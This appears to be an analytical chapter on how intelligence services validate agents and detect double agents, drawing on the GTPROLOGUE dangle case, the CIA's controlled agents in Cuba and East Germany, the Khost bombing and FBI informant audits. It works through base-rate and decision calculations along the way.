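When the National Research Council reported in 2003, researchers were already trying to detect lies from faces, voices and brain activity, but none of these methods had yet outperformed the polygraph. Mulligan thinks artificial intelligence could now help with validating agents, and cites a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues whose model distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy. The model used facial muscle movements, gaze direction, head position and micro-expressions, which are involuntary facial movements almost too brief to notice. Mulligan points out that this was a laboratory result and that the model would doubtless do worse in the field.

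Even if such a system were 98 percent accurate, most of the people it flagged could be innocent. Suppose a service tests 10,000 people, 1 percent of whom are lying, and the system is wrong about 2 percent of liars and 2 percent of honest people. It flags 98 of the 100 liars and 198 of the 9,900 honest people, so about one in three of the 296 people flagged is a liar. If only 1 person in 1,000 were lying, as in the National Research Council's example, about 1 in 21 of those flagged would be a liar.

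The system would be much more useful with the draughtsman. If its error rates held for people like him, a flag would raise the estimate from 20 percent to about 92 percent, and a clean result would lower it to about half a percent. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show whether the two error rates are equal, and laboratory subjects are not trained agents. If both error rates rose to 20 percent in the field, a flag would raise the estimate only to 50 percent. At those rates, only about 1 in 26 of the people flagged in the group of 10,000 with 100 liars would be lying.

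Adding a polygraph might not solve this, because both tests may react to fear even though they record different things. A nervous honest volunteer could fail both, and a calm liar could pass both. Someone would have to give both tests to the same people to find out how often the tests' errors coincide. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods but found no serious studies of doing so.

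Any lie detector is also limited to what the agent knows when he takes the test. Begoum's rare unwitting double agent could pass honestly, because he doesn't know another service is manipulating him. The engineer could also pass honestly in his first year, before the home service caught him with the camera.

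## A false volunteer examined step by step: GTPROLOGUE, 1987 to 1990

GTPROLOGUE was the CIA's code name for Aleksandr Zhomov, an officer of the KGB's Second Chief Directorate who volunteered to spy for the CIA. He was a dangle, a false volunteer working under KGB control, from the start. For about three years he dealt with the CIA almost entirely through papers left in a parked car, and the CIA never had a chance to polygraph him. It suspected early that he was a dangle but could not establish this by the usual tests, and it finally settled the question by offering him an escape from the Soviet Union.

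Orleans had only public sources to work from, and they conflict even on when the case began. In their book, Milt Bearden, who ran the CIA's Soviet division during the last part of the case, and the journalist James Risen date the first approach to May 1987. Sandra Grimes and Jeanne Vertefeuille, two CIA officers who hunted for Ames, date it to June 1988. Orleans prefers the earlier date because more of the evidence supports it. Valentin Klimenko, who directed the operation for the KGB, published his own version in 2018, but Orleans set it aside because it contradicts the English-language accounts on important points and no other source supports it. This choice is defensible, but it means that much of what we know about the KGB's planning comes from American books.

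### The losses the KGB had to explain

In 1985 and 1986 the KGB arrested one CIA agent after another. Ames had betrayed most of them, and so many arrests at once put him in danger because they suggested a leak. According to the US Congress report on his case, the CIA's counterintelligence officers had assumed that the KGB would never expose a mole this way. Ames's handlers told him they regretted the arrests but believed the Soviet political leadership had felt it had little choice. The CIA lost more than 20 operations, and Edward Lee Howard could plausibly have betrayed fewer than half of them.

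From at least 1986, the KGB tried to give the CIA other explanations. One was that it had penetrated the CIA's office in the Moscow embassy by technical means, such as bugs. Between March and October 1986, a CIA officer in Bonn received six anonymous letters whose writer claimed to be in the KGB and blamed the loss of one agent on such a penetration. The CIA later concluded that this "Mister X" did not exist.

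The KGB's other explanation was that its watchers in Moscow had become extraordinarily skilful and that the CIA's officers and agents had been careless. Zhomov's main task was to deliver this story to the CIA, which would have less reason to look for a traitor at headquarters if it believed it.

Some people in the CIA already found the idea plausible. A senior official who reviewed the lost cases in 1986 concluded that problems evident in each case could account for its failure. Officers in Moscow were also starting to fear that the KGB could follow them unnoticed. Orleans found nothing in public sources to show whether Ames had told the KGB about these fears before it chose its story.

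### A contact plan that prevented questioning

Klimenko reportedly met Zhomov away from KGB premises on 22 December 1986 and gave him a month to plan an operation against the Americans. Zhomov was 32, had served in the KGB for ten years and spoke nearly perfect English. He supervised the teams that followed CIA officers around Moscow. He now took personal charge of watching Jack Downing, the head of the CIA's office there. This gave him an excuse to get close to Downing.

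Downing regularly took the Red Arrow, the night train between Moscow and Leningrad. One night in May 1987, in the last carriage, Zhomov passed him a long note and recent surveillance photographs of Downing and his wife. Zhomov accurately described his job in the note but did not give his name. He wrote that he was frustrated with the Soviet system, that his marriage was failing, and that he wanted to earn the CIA's help in moving to America. He also set out exactly how they would communicate.

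Each Friday night, Downing was to park outside one of several restaurants or cinemas, leave the car unlocked with his briefcase inside, and go in. Zhomov would search the briefcase on the pretext of looking for diplomatic mail. He would leave documents in it and take any specially marked envelope Downing had left him. Downing went out every Friday, but Zhomov made contact only about once a month, at times Downing could not predict. They could also exchange papers on the Red Arrow, which Downing now took only once every three months.

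Zhomov had a plausible reason for every restriction. He told the CIA that KGB surveillance was almost impossible to escape, so the CIA could hardly expect him to slip away for a long meeting, and his own watchers would notice his absence. Officers of his directorate had no professional reason to travel, so the CIA could not suggest meeting in another country. As far as the public record shows, no CIA officer ever questioned him at length.

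The arrangement also reversed the usual relationship between a case officer and his agent. Zhomov decided when they made contact and where Downing spent his Friday evenings, while Downing had little leverage beyond threatening to expose Zhomov or stop cooperating. The KGB was also protecting itself, because an officer who met Americans so briefly, in a city the KGB controlled, would have struggled to defect for real.

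### True information that cost the KGB little

In June 1987 Zhomov delivered documents describing a KGB plan to send the CIA's Moscow office a series of attractive dangles, so that CIA officers would be too busy checking false volunteers to deal with real ones. The dangles began in July and continued for another four months, and they matched his descriptions.

Also in June, he gave the CIA a complete and accurate list of the agents the KGB had arrested in 1985 and 1986, with what had happened to each. He attributed all the arrests to surveillance and poor CIA methods. He added the KGB's assessments of Downing and Downing's predecessor.

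Orleans describes this feed material as highly sensitive. The KGB gave away less than that suggests, though the dangle campaign did take work. It had already arrested the agents on the list, and the CIA had been learning of their arrests for two years. The CIA would have met the dangles anyway, and the KGB seems to have cared little about them except as support for Zhomov.

When his prediction came true, it was good evidence that he had access to KGB plans and was not a fabricator, but poor evidence that he was loyal, because the KGB could make the prediction come true if he was its dangle.

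### Why the CIA ran a volunteer it doubted

The CIA's Soviet division began arguing about GTPROLOGUE within weeks. Some of its leaders were uneasy that he had appeared just when they most wanted to know why their agents had been caught. Burton Gerber, the division's chief, and his deputy, Paul Redmond, were suspicious but decided to run him. He would be a valuable source if he was genuine, and even if he was a dangle, his reports would help show what the KGB wanted to mislead the CIA about.

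The CIA could gain from a dangle only if it eventually decided that he was one, so this reasoning does not show that it would gain either way. A CIA officer who was sure in 1987 that Zhomov was controlled could have taken his surveillance story as a hint that the real cause lay elsewhere, perhaps in a mole. An officer who remained unsure could neither draw that conclusion nor safely believe the story.

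Running him also took more work than it first appeared. If the CIA rejected the dangles he had predicted, the KGB might wonder who had warned it, and GTPROLOGUE, if genuine, would be in danger. The division therefore told the Moscow office to run them, although it knew the KGB had sent them. They soon took up most of the office's staff and time. When a KGB mistake plainly exposed two of them, the CIA had an excuse to drop both but apparently kept running them. By protecting Zhomov, the CIA had let the KGB achieve what he had said was the campaign's purpose.

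### The rule that the KGB never dangled staff officers

Zhomov's rank was a strong argument in his favour, because many officers in the Soviet division believed that the KGB never used its own staff officers as dangles. This belief came from a study of Soviet sources and volunteers that Gerber completed in July 1971. The study was part of a dispute over Angleton's suspicions. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) recounts that Angleton came to think even Penkovsky was a provocation. Gerber attributed the absence of staff-officer dangles to the KGB's fear of a real defection, and FBI agents separately came to the same view.

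Orleans found no sign that Gerber himself presented the pattern as a guarantee. But after the Angleton years, officers who wanted to work with Soviet sources again must have welcomed a rule that cleared some volunteers.

Dangling a staff officer could do the KGB great harm if he really defected, because he knew how the service worked. The risk was much smaller with Zhomov, who had little chance of getting away because he operated in Moscow under a contact plan that almost never brought him face to face with an American.

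Once the KGB knew about the rule, it had a reason to break it. Suppose that 10 percent of genuine volunteers are staff officers but only 1 percent of dangles are. If the CIA starts with a 20 percent estimate that a volunteer is controlled, learning that he is a staff officer lowers it to about 2 percent. If the KGB then discovers how the CIA reasons and uses staff officers for 20 percent of its dangles, the same fact should raise the estimate from 20 percent to about 33 percent. CIA officers who kept using the old figures would be most confident in the dangles that the KGB had designed to exploit their reasoning.

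Orleans infers that Ames probably told the KGB about the rule, since he had held several posts in the Soviet division and coached the KGB on making its dangles more convincing. Howard may have given similar advice. Orleans does not date the coaching, so it may have come after the KGB planned Zhomov's approach. The KGB could also have decided on its own that the Moscow setting made the risk acceptable.

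Gerber did not treat Zhomov's rank as proof. He was still sceptical when he left the division in 1989.

### Warning signs and innocent explanations

Orleans drew his list of warning signs from this case. In Zhomov's particular position, each had a possible innocent explanation.

| What the CIA could see | How it could fit a genuine volunteer |
|---|---|
| After his first reports, he supplied nothing certain to hurt the KGB | He had used his best material to prove himself and was saving the rest until he was safe |
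| He claimed limited access to secrets his post should have shown him | Asking for files outside his daily work might have exposed him |
| His answers to test questions were vague or improbable | He didn't know, or couldn't explain himself properly in a short note |
| He controlled the time and method of every contact | He knew KGB surveillance better than the CIA did, and a mistake could kill him |
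| His motive seemed too weak for such a dangerous step | People often explain their own motives badly, especially to strangers |
| He appeared just when the CIA needed what he knew | He knew about the arrests and realised what the information was worth |
| He wanted to leave the country but never asked when he could | He was frightened of the journey or could not decide to go |
| The KGB handled its other dangles clumsily, although he described it as brilliant | Its watchers might have been much better than the officers running its dangles |

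Several of these signs had the same cause. The contact plan made it hard to test him or follow up on his vague answers.

His failure to ask for an escape date was harder to excuse, because he had offered to spy in order to get to America. When the CIA asked him difficult questions, he said he was withholding his most sensitive information until the agency got him out.

The clumsy dangles should also have raised more doubts than they did. The CIA's Moscow office apparently blamed the clumsiness on the KGB's generally poor methods. That explanation was reasonable, but it conflicted with Zhomov's claim that the same directorate had caught so many agents through skill.

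Counterintelligence officers in the Soviet division wanted to question him more sharply. Some of the division's leaders resisted, worried that this would "make him mad" and that he might stop cooperating. A genuine agent might have taken offence, but this reasoning would lead the CIA to test its agents least when it most wanted to believe them. Orleans suggests that "the hunger", a case officer's desire for a spectacular success, may help explain why the division did not press harder.

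### Papushin's evidence and the straw polls

In November 1989 Sergey Papushin, a former officer of Zhomov's directorate, defected to the FBI in New Jersey. When the CIA questioned him, he recognised GTPROLOGUE in a photograph as his old colleague Zhomov, which finally gave the CIA a name. Papushin showed no sign of knowing that Zhomov was in touch with the CIA, but he described him as happily married and devoted to his daughter. GTPROLOGUE had told the CIA that his failed marriage was one reason he wanted to leave.

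Papushin's evidence was useful because it came from outside the channel that Zhomov controlled. But it was modest, because colleagues often know little about each other's marriages, and a marriage can fail after a colleague has moved on. The evidence mattered more when combined with Zhomov's weak reports and poor answers. Orleans considers Zhomov's stated motive the weakest part of the KGB's operation, because the KGB did little to support his story of an unhappy home.

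By April 1990 five people at CIA headquarters were allowed to know about the case. After each exchange with GTPROLOGUE, they took an informal vote on whether he was genuine, and a majority thought so only about half the time. One person changing his mind could change the majority, so this doesn't mean they put the chance at 50 percent. But after almost three years, his messages still hadn't settled the question.

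### The offer of escape

Bearden, who had succeeded Gerber, also had doubts about Zhomov. His division decided to take GTPROLOGUE at his word and try to get him out of the country, an approach it called "no exit". On 5 April 1990, Richard Stolz, the head of the CIA's operations directorate, approved the attempt on Bearden's recommendation.

GTPROLOGUE was to travel to Estonia and take a ferry to Helsinki, using an American passport that CIA technicians had altered. He agreed to the plan and supplied photographs, and the CIA left the passport for him at a hiding place in Moscow. He was supposed to set off on 10 July.

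GTPROLOGUE had not reached Helsinki by 14 July. That night Mike Cline, who now headed the Moscow office, took the Red Arrow train to Leningrad with his wife in case GTPROLOGUE tried to explain himself. A man who may have been Zhomov slipped her an angry note. The writer complained that the identity in the passport was too dangerous to use, and said he would lie low and get in touch when it was safe. In Leningrad the Clines were under especially heavy surveillance, and Zhomov was openly among the watchers. The division's leaders concluded that the KGB had controlled GTPROLOGUE from the beginning, and ended the case.

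This test worked better than the earlier ones because the KGB could not risk letting Zhomov pass it. A genuine volunteer who made the journey would have received what he had asked for in his first note. For the KGB, the journey would have meant sending Zhomov, who knew how it watched Americans in Moscow, to a place where the CIA could question him for months and he could decide to stay. The CIA could learn much less from the steps before the journey, because the KGB lost nothing when he sent photographs and collected the passport, and it gained an example of the CIA's work.

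His failure to arrive did not by itself prove that he was a false volunteer. A genuine volunteer might have distrusted the passport or lost his nerve, or the KGB might have caught him that spring and forced him to write the note. But fear does not explain well why he appeared openly with the surveillance team, and his later career makes an arrest unlikely. He rose to colonel-general in the FSB, the Russian security service that took over from his directorate, and headed its department for operations against Americans. The FSB would hardly have given that post to a man the KGB had caught trying to defect.

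The CIA had a good reason not to offer escape at once. If GTPROLOGUE was genuine, he was more useful inside the KGB than in Helsinki, because moving him would end his access. If he was false, the KGB would learn an escape route that a real agent might need. But this reason weakened as his reports became less useful. According to Orleans's dates, GTPROLOGUE delivered his important information in the summer of 1987, so the CIA could probably have offered him escape a year or two earlier without losing much.

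### What the KGB gained

The KGB learned what the CIA most wanted to know and how it communicated secretly in Moscow. It could also study two heads of the CIA's Moscow office and keep their staff busy. It probably took the CIA's money too. The CIA reportedly paid GTPROLOGUE well, though claims that he received more than $1 million are unproven. A former CIA officer told Orleans that such money was not wasted, because KGB officers who knew about it would learn that the CIA kept its promises to volunteers.

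The KGB also benefited when the CIA mistakenly rejected Fedorenko in 1989, apparently relying on what GTPROLOGUE had reported about dangles. During 1990 Ames, who didn't know that the KGB controlled Zhomov, warned his handlers about GTPROLOGUE. Because the KGB already knew the facts, it could use his warning to check whether he was still well informed and willing to share what he knew.

In return, the CIA got almost nothing except an accurate list of the agents it had lost and advance warning of dangles that then took up its officers' time.

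It is much less clear that Zhomov achieved the operation's purpose, which was to protect Ames. Orleans found no evidence that the CIA ever considered the surveillance story more likely than a mole. At most, officers thought it worth investigating. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies*, the CIA had also created a small mole-hunting unit in October 1986, months before the approach on the train.

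The KGB may only have wanted to delay the CIA's hunt, as Orleans suggests, and the CIA was certainly slow. Its investigators did not begin to focus on Ames until November 1989, as one of several people, and did not concentrate on him until the spring of 1991. But Zhomov was not the only possible reason for the delay. The US Congress report describes newer Soviet cases that seemed to be surviving, which apparently led some CIA officers to think the cause of the losses was no longer active. And if Grimes and Vertefeuille are right that Zhomov first made contact in June 1988, he cannot have caused the lack of progress during the first 20 months of the hunt.

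## When most of a service's agents are controlled

In June 1987, a Cuban defector told the CIA that nearly all its agents in Cuba were working for Fidel Castro's government. Nearly all its East German agents turned out to be double agents too. Benjamin Fischer, a former chief historian of the CIA, examined both cases in a 2016 article, *Doubles Troubles*, and concluded that the agency had recruited double agents "on an industrial scale".

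According to the Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure*, Fischer counted nearly 100 false recruits in Cuba, East Germany, the Soviet Union and later Russia. He knew the subject from working on Soviet affairs at the CIA, but he also had a grievance. He sued the agency in 1996 for allegedly mistreating him after he criticised its handling of the Ames case. His figures therefore need checking against other accounts.

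### Cuba

On 6 June 1987 Florentino Aspillaga Lombard, a Cuban intelligence major stationed in Czechoslovakia, drove an embassy car to Vienna and gave himself up to American diplomats. The newspaper columnists Anderson and Van Atta described his revelations in *CIA, Cubans in Looking-Glass War*. According to their intelligence sources, he said that nearly every spy the CIA had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 had been a double agent. These agents had reportedly either been loyal to Castro from the beginning or been turned later by Cuban intelligence.

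Aspillaga said he had taken part in at least 55 operations that used double agents against the CIA.

Havana soon confirmed much of his story. Over several weeks that summer, Cuban television broadcast a documentary in which double agents came forward and described their work. The accounts of the deception differ in how many people they count:

| Account | Controlled agents | Duration |
|---|---|---|
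| Aspillaga, as Fischer reports him | About four dozen | Given as 40 years, which is impossible |
| CIA sources of Anderson and Van Atta | Nearly every agent recruited in Cuba | From the early 1960s |
| Cuban television | 27 | Up to 20 years |

The figure of 40 years must be a mistake, because Castro took power in 1959. The deception can have lasted 28 years at most. The numbers of agents are compatible, since Cuba may have chosen to show only some of its people. But none of these accounts gives the total number of agents the CIA had in Cuba, so "nearly every" depends on Aspillaga's word and on whatever the CIA could confirm.

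The Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, 'Double Agents' Claim* reports that American officials at the time dismissed the broadcasts as an attempt to endanger American diplomats, distract Cubans from problems at home and blunt the effect of a recent defection. Cuba may well have wanted all of that, but the claims could still be true. The programmes also showed the CIA's communications and photographic equipment, which the agency could recognise. Cuba gave up little by exposing these agents, because it had to assume that Aspillaga had already named them.

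Some people doubted Aspillaga himself. A former American counterintelligence official told the Miami Herald in September 1987 that Aspillaga sounded "more like a cop" than a senior intelligence officer and might be misleading the CIA. The suspicion was reasonable, because if the CIA did have a few genuine agents left in Cuba, a false defector could discredit them all by saying that every agent was controlled.

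The Cuban broadcasts largely remove this doubt for the 27 agents they covered, but the public evidence on the others is thinner. Anderson and Van Atta wrote that Aspillaga had supplied enough names and dates to convince the CIA, and Robert Gates, a later CIA director, acknowledged that double agents had duped the agency in Cuba.

### What the Cuban agents had passed

These accounts do not list the tests the Cuban agents took, but the equipment displayed on Cuban television shows that the CIA trusted at least some of them enough to issue it. Begoum advised officers to judge how far the other side trusted an agent by looking at his equipment, and Cuban intelligence could judge the CIA's trust the same way.

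The CIA had known for decades that a whole set of its agents could be false. *CIA and the Polygraph* (Sullivan, 2017) describes a 1951 proposal to use the polygraph to help validate agents. During the Korean War, CIA polygraph examiners uncovered a large double-agent operation among teams that the South Koreans were sending into the North. Any checks the CIA made in Cuba did not end the deception before Aspillaga exposed it.

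The CIA's low opinion of Cuban intelligence probably made the checks less effective. Spyscape's *How Cuban Spies Became World Class Intelligence Traffickers* quotes Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst, who wrote that the Americans viewed Cuban intelligence officers as "bush-league amateurs" until the summer of 1987. Aspillaga said the Cubans had deliberately encouraged this view.

Officers who underrated the Cubans would also have found a passed test far too reassuring. Suppose every genuine agent passes a test, as do 30 percent of controlled ones. An officer who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that his agent is controlled would lower that estimate to below 2 percent after a pass. If 80 percent of such agents are controlled, the correct figure after a pass is about 55 percent.

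### East Germany

The Ministry of State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and intelligence service. Markus Wolf, who led its foreign intelligence arm for more than three decades, wrote in his memoir that by the late 1980s he knew that every CIA agent who had worked in East Germany had either been on his side from the start or had changed sides under Stasi control. All of them, he wrote, were delivering information and disinformation that his officers had selected.

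Wolf had no source inside the CIA to tell him this. Two other Stasi officers, Klaus Eichner and Andreas Dobbert, admitted in a 2009 book that their service had tried to place agents in the agency and failed. The Stasi relied on double agents and ordinary counterespionage. In one case, according to the Washington Free Beacon, Wolf identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans and sent him double agents to recruit.

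The former Stasi officers had reputations to protect, and they could not count agents they had failed to notice. Eichner and Dobbert wrote that they had been able to detect every CIA operation on East German territory, but a service that had missed some agents might sincerely write the same thing. Even if they did detect every operation, they did not necessarily control the agent in each one.

American admissions are better evidence, because the people who made them had reason to say otherwise. Gates included East Germany when he said double agents had duped the CIA. Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the failure had lasted more than 20 years. If the CIA had run a successful agent in East Germany whom the Stasi never found, its former leaders would probably have known.

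Fischer goes further, calling the failure "wall-to-wall" and writing that from 1961 to 1989 the CIA's intelligence on East Germany was exactly what Wolf wanted it to know. That claim is too strong if it covers more than agents' reports, because Wolf could not decide what satellites photographed.

Fischer's two examples are also weak. The CIA had no advance warning of the Berlin Wall in 1961, but few officials knew of the plan, so genuine agents without high-level access would have missed it too. In 1989 the CIA learned from cable television that the Wall was opening, but no agent could have warned it, because nobody had planned to open the Wall that night. A party spokesman had announced new travel rules prematurely at a press conference, and crowds then pressed the border guards until they opened the gates.

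### How a whole set of agents goes bad

If each of 48 agents had an independent 20 percent chance of being controlled, the service would expect about ten to be controlled, and almost never all 48. A result like the Cuban one therefore needs a shared cause.

One such cause is that controlled agents last longer. Suppose a service starts with ten genuine agents and ten dangles in the same country. Each year the security service there arrests a third of the remaining genuine agents and none of its own dangles. After five years, one or two genuine agents are left beside the ten dangles, so nearly nine in ten of the remaining agents are controlled. The proportion is even higher if the security service turns the agents it catches instead of arresting them. Officers who value long service will therefore value the controlled agents most.

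Agents may also share a recruiter or a method. Once Wolf knew which CIA officer was looking for East Germans, he could send that officer as many as he liked. Each double agent brought back the CIA's questions, equipment and instructions, which helped the Stasi or the Cubans prepare the next one.

Fischer adds that the CIA seldom managed to recruit agents directly in the Soviet Union, so it depended on volunteers, and the KGB could send fake ones. This dependence was a weakness, but the CIA would have lost Tolkachev if it had kept to the policy of refusing volunteers.

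### The reports of 1986 to 1994

The CIA knew or suspected that some of its Soviet and Russian agents were controlled, and still sent their reports to people who did not know. John Deutch, then the director, disclosed this in October 1995 after two investigations. An independent team had spent a year and a half assessing the damage Ames had done, and the CIA's inspector general, Frederick Hitz, had written a special report at Deutch's request.

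In *Statement to the Public on the Ames Damage Assessment*, Deutch (1995) said the most troubling new finding was that readers of some of the agency's most sensitive reports had not been warned that Soviet or Russian intelligence controlled, or might have controlled, the sources.

CIA rules allowed officers to circulate information from a double agent as long as the report made his status clear. In December, Deutch said the CIA had sent out 95 reports without a proper warning, 35 from agents it knew to be controlled and 60 from agents it suspected (Los Angeles Times, *CIA Chief Gives New Details on Damage Done by Ames*, 1995). Three of the 95 went to the president. A month earlier, Senator Arlen Specter, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, had said that 11 reached presidents.

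The damage assessment team started with about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994. Many other reports from controlled agents did carry a warning, so the 95 without one measure how often officers broke the labelling rule, not how often the KGB deceived the CIA.

According to Specter, the middle-ranking officers who circulated the reports thought they had screened out the disinformation. Others worried that a warning would make readers ignore good intelligence. But an opposing service can also mislead with true reports. Suppose the shipyard engineer, under his home service's control, delivers genuine records of five successful tests of the submarine's sonar, while the home service withholds records of ten failures. An officer who checks the five records will find nothing to remove, but a naval planner who reads them will overrate the sonar unless somebody tells him who chose them.

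### How much harm the reports did

Specter said the reports had inflated American views of Soviet military strength and might have cost billions in unnecessary weapons. Intelligence officials replied that the Pentagon would never buy a weapon on a spy's word alone. Deutch thought the Soviets had probably meant to influence American military research and purchasing, and that the effect ranged from negligible to measurable "but only on the margin". The assessment found no major case in which Soviet deception had led arms control negotiators to give something up.

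The method could easily have missed smaller effects. According to a CIA memo, the team asked defence organisations to list reports that had had a major impact on programmes, policies or doctrine. The answers depended on officials remembering which reports had changed their minds and being willing to say so. Specter and the committee's vice chairman, Bob Kerrey, also objected that the CIA had not fully reviewed every report and that the State Department had taken no part.

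The Soviet motive is also unclear. *The CIA*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that the American military build-up had helped to bankrupt the Soviet Union, so frightening Washington further would have hurt Moscow. It suggested that the KGB might have been trying to undermine Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to slow the arms race. Without the KGB's files, this is speculation. No one has proven the claim that billions were wasted, but the finding that the effects were marginal is reliable only if the survey behind it is.

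### Why nobody inside stopped it

Hitz recommended that the CIA hold 12 people responsible, 11 of whom had already retired. Deutch reprimanded the one who was still employed. He banned two of the retirees from working for the agency again and said he would have dismissed them if they had still been employed. He reprimanded or warned four more and took no action against the remaining five. Three former directors, William Webster, Gates and James Woolsey, protested that they could not be blamed for reports they had known nothing about.

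The failures lasted decades in Cuba and East Germany and continued in the Soviet division. The officers in all three cases faced similar incentives, which seem to explain the failures better than individual carelessness does.

To change those incentives, Deutch announced that the CIA would stop using the number of recruitments as the main measure of an officer's success and would judge the quality of the recruitments instead. Under the old measure, officers got credit for signing up an agent whether or not the agent was genuine. Fischer likewise blamed careerism.

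A service questions an agent who seems valuable more gently than an ordinary one, as happened with GTPROLOGUE. It is even more reluctant to press him when he is one of the few agents it has left. After the arrests of 1985 and 1986, the CIA's Soviet division still had to produce reports, and the Pentagon wanted them. Fischer accuses the CIA of letting the division use agents it knew to be false to "cover up the loss of all its bona fide agents". The damage assessment does not establish that motive. But a division in that position would have had strong reasons not to declare its remaining agents worthless, and so would SOE's Dutch section.

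The people who ran the cases also had most of the say in validating them. They held the files, decided what to ask the agent, interpreted his answers and described him to the readers of his reports. Deutch said that counterintelligence had become neglected, poorly staffed and lax, so the officers whose job was to object were in a weak position.

Fischer reports that the CIA defended itself by saying that even controlled agents had supplied some good intelligence. They probably had, since feed material is often true. But a service could say the same of any well-run double agent, so by that reasoning it would never drop one.

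### The Agent Validation System

Orleans writes that the CIA began developing a formal counterintelligence review of its agents, the Agent Validation System, in 1987, before the scandal, because of earlier cases. It introduced the system to its operations directorate in 1991. The system was meant to test every source systematically for hostile control while leaving room for officers' instincts.

The validation system's early record is poor. Officers kept circulating unlabelled reports from suspect agents until 1994, three years after the system was introduced. The CIA knew or suspected that the sources were controlled, but the people running the agents did not tell the people reading the reports. A validation system can therefore correctly identify controlled agents and still fail to prevent the harm.

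Ames, who spied for Moscow from inside the CIA, may also have betrayed the new system. According to Deutch, he gave Moscow the CIA's methods for validating agents, among other things. Deutch did not say whether these included the new system, but Ames kept spying until his arrest in February 1994.

In October 1995, only four years after the first validation system, Deutch announced a "revitalized" one. Teams that included analysts and counterintelligence officers would join each case from the start, so the case officer would no longer judge his own agent alone. A separate review under the National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for all the American agencies, would help readers understand where sensitive reports came from.

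These changes addressed the right weaknesses, but the new emphasis on quality had its own. Officers usually judge an agent's quality by what he delivers or promises, and an opposing service can have a false agent promise a great deal.

### Khost, December 2009

Humam al-Balawi was a Jordanian doctor who wrote for jihadist websites under a false name. Jordan's intelligence service arrested him in January 2009, held him for a few days and believed it had persuaded him to work against al-Qaeda. In March he left for the tribal areas of Pakistan.

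Later that year he sent back a video of himself with a senior al-Qaeda figure. In the autumn he reported that he was treating Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command. The CIA had been hunting Zawahiri for years, and word of the new source, whom no CIA officer had ever met, reached the White House.

The video proved that al-Balawi had access to al-Qaeda. It was much weaker evidence of his loyalty, because al-Qaeda could film its own member with its own volunteer while giving up almost nothing. The claim about Zawahiri required giving up even less.

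About three weeks before the meeting, a Jordanian intelligence officer warned a CIA officer in Amman that al-Balawi might be luring the Americans into a trap. The CIA officer suspected the Jordanian was jealous of the colleague who handled the case, and did not pass the warning on.

On 30 December 2009 a driver brought al-Balawi from the Pakistani border to the CIA's base at Khost in eastern Afghanistan. Guards let the car through without searching him. More than a dozen people had gathered to meet him, and he detonated a bomb under his clothes, killing seven CIA officers and contractors, his Jordanian handler and the Afghan driver.

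The CIA reviewed the attack and concluded that it had not fully vetted al-Balawi or taken sufficient security precautions. Its director, Leon Panetta, announced the findings in October 2010. He attributed the lapses to failures of communication, documentation and management across several parts of the agency, and he disciplined nobody. He accepted 23 recommendations, and the CIA set up a counterintelligence vetting group within its counterterrorism centre.

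The meeting was supposed to be the CIA's first chance to assess al-Balawi in person. Because he seemed valuable, officers were eager to meet him and make him feel welcome, so they relaxed the precautions that a first meeting with an unvetted man required. They could have met him elsewhere with fewer people, or searched him at the gate. A genuine agent might have resented the search, but that risk was small compared with the risk of letting him in unsearched.

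Khost also differs from the Cuban and East German cases because al-Qaeda needed al-Balawi to succeed only once. Cuba and the Stasi needed their false agents to last, which gave the CIA years to notice its mistake.

### The FBI's informants

The FBI has a similar problem with its confidential human sources, or informants. Many report on crime and have no link to a foreign service, but their handlers still have to find out whether they are honest. Orleans compares the CIA's wish to believe in GTPROLOGUE with FBI cases in which high-level criminals used their handlers' trust to further their own crimes.

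In November 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general published an audit of how the FBI validated its informants. The FBI was spending an average of about $42 million a year on payments to them. The auditors found that the FBI had not followed the attorney general's guidelines, particularly for informants it had used for more than five years. The FBI had a backlog of these long-term informants awaiting review, too few trained staff to review them, and no automated way to track them.

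Some of the reviewers told the auditors that they had been discouraged from writing down their conclusions and recommendations. An FBI informant may later testify in a criminal trial, where prosecutors have to disclose material that damages a witness's credibility, so a written doubt can make the government lose a case. But if a reviewer moves to another job without recording a doubt, the next handler will find no sign of it in the file.

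The guidelines were right to single out long-term informants. Their handlers have usually grown familiar with them, and several investigations may depend on one informant. The FBI would also lose most by discovering that it had been wrong about them. The FBI agreed to changes after the audit, but the CIA's experience after 1991 suggests that a new procedure helps little unless reviewers can record a doubt and somebody outside the case is required to act on it.

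## Deciding what to do with a doubtful agent

A service that has recorded a doubt about an agent still has to act on it. It has four choices:

- Run him fully. The service treats him as genuine, gives him good equipment and lets commanders rely on his reports.
- Run him with limited exposure. It keeps taking his reports but gives him nothing it can't afford to lose. He gets old equipment and a case officer the other side already knows, and readers of his reports get a warning.
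- Run him as a known double. It has concluded that the other side controls him, and it hides that conclusion.
- End the case.

Begoum gave several reasons for running a known double. When the other side caught an American agent in a denied area and turned him, the Americans often kept the case going in the hope of keeping him alive. A known double also lets a service see how its opponent runs such cases, what it uses as feed material and how senior the people who release that material are. The service can also mislead the opponent about its own skills, hide other operations behind the case and keep the opponent's staff busy.

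Begoum compared this to playing poker with a professional who has marked the cards and "presumably" doesn't know that you can read the marks too. But the opposing service may find out. Once Ames had told the KGB which of its dangles the CIA had recognised, the KGB could treat whatever the CIA told those dangles as an attempt to mislead it. The opposing service can also end the operation whenever it likes. Begoum described Soviet-controlled agents who worked for a Western service for a year or two, then went home and denounced it on the radio.

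### A worked decision

The choice depends on how likely it is that the agent is controlled and on what the service stands to gain or lose. Suppose the recruiting service puts these invented values on the draughtsman from the shipyard:

| | If he is genuine | If he is controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Full use | Gains 10 | Loses 40 |
| Limited use | Gains 6 | Loses 8 |
| Dropping him | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that he is controlled. The average result of full use is 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p. For limited use it is 6(1 − p) − 8p, or 6 − 14p. Full use is better than limited use when p is below 4/36, about 11 percent. Limited use is better than dropping him when p is below 6/14, about 43 percent.

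| Probability that he is controlled | Full use | Limited use | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.0 | 5.4 | Full use |
| 20% | 0 | 3.2 | Limited use |
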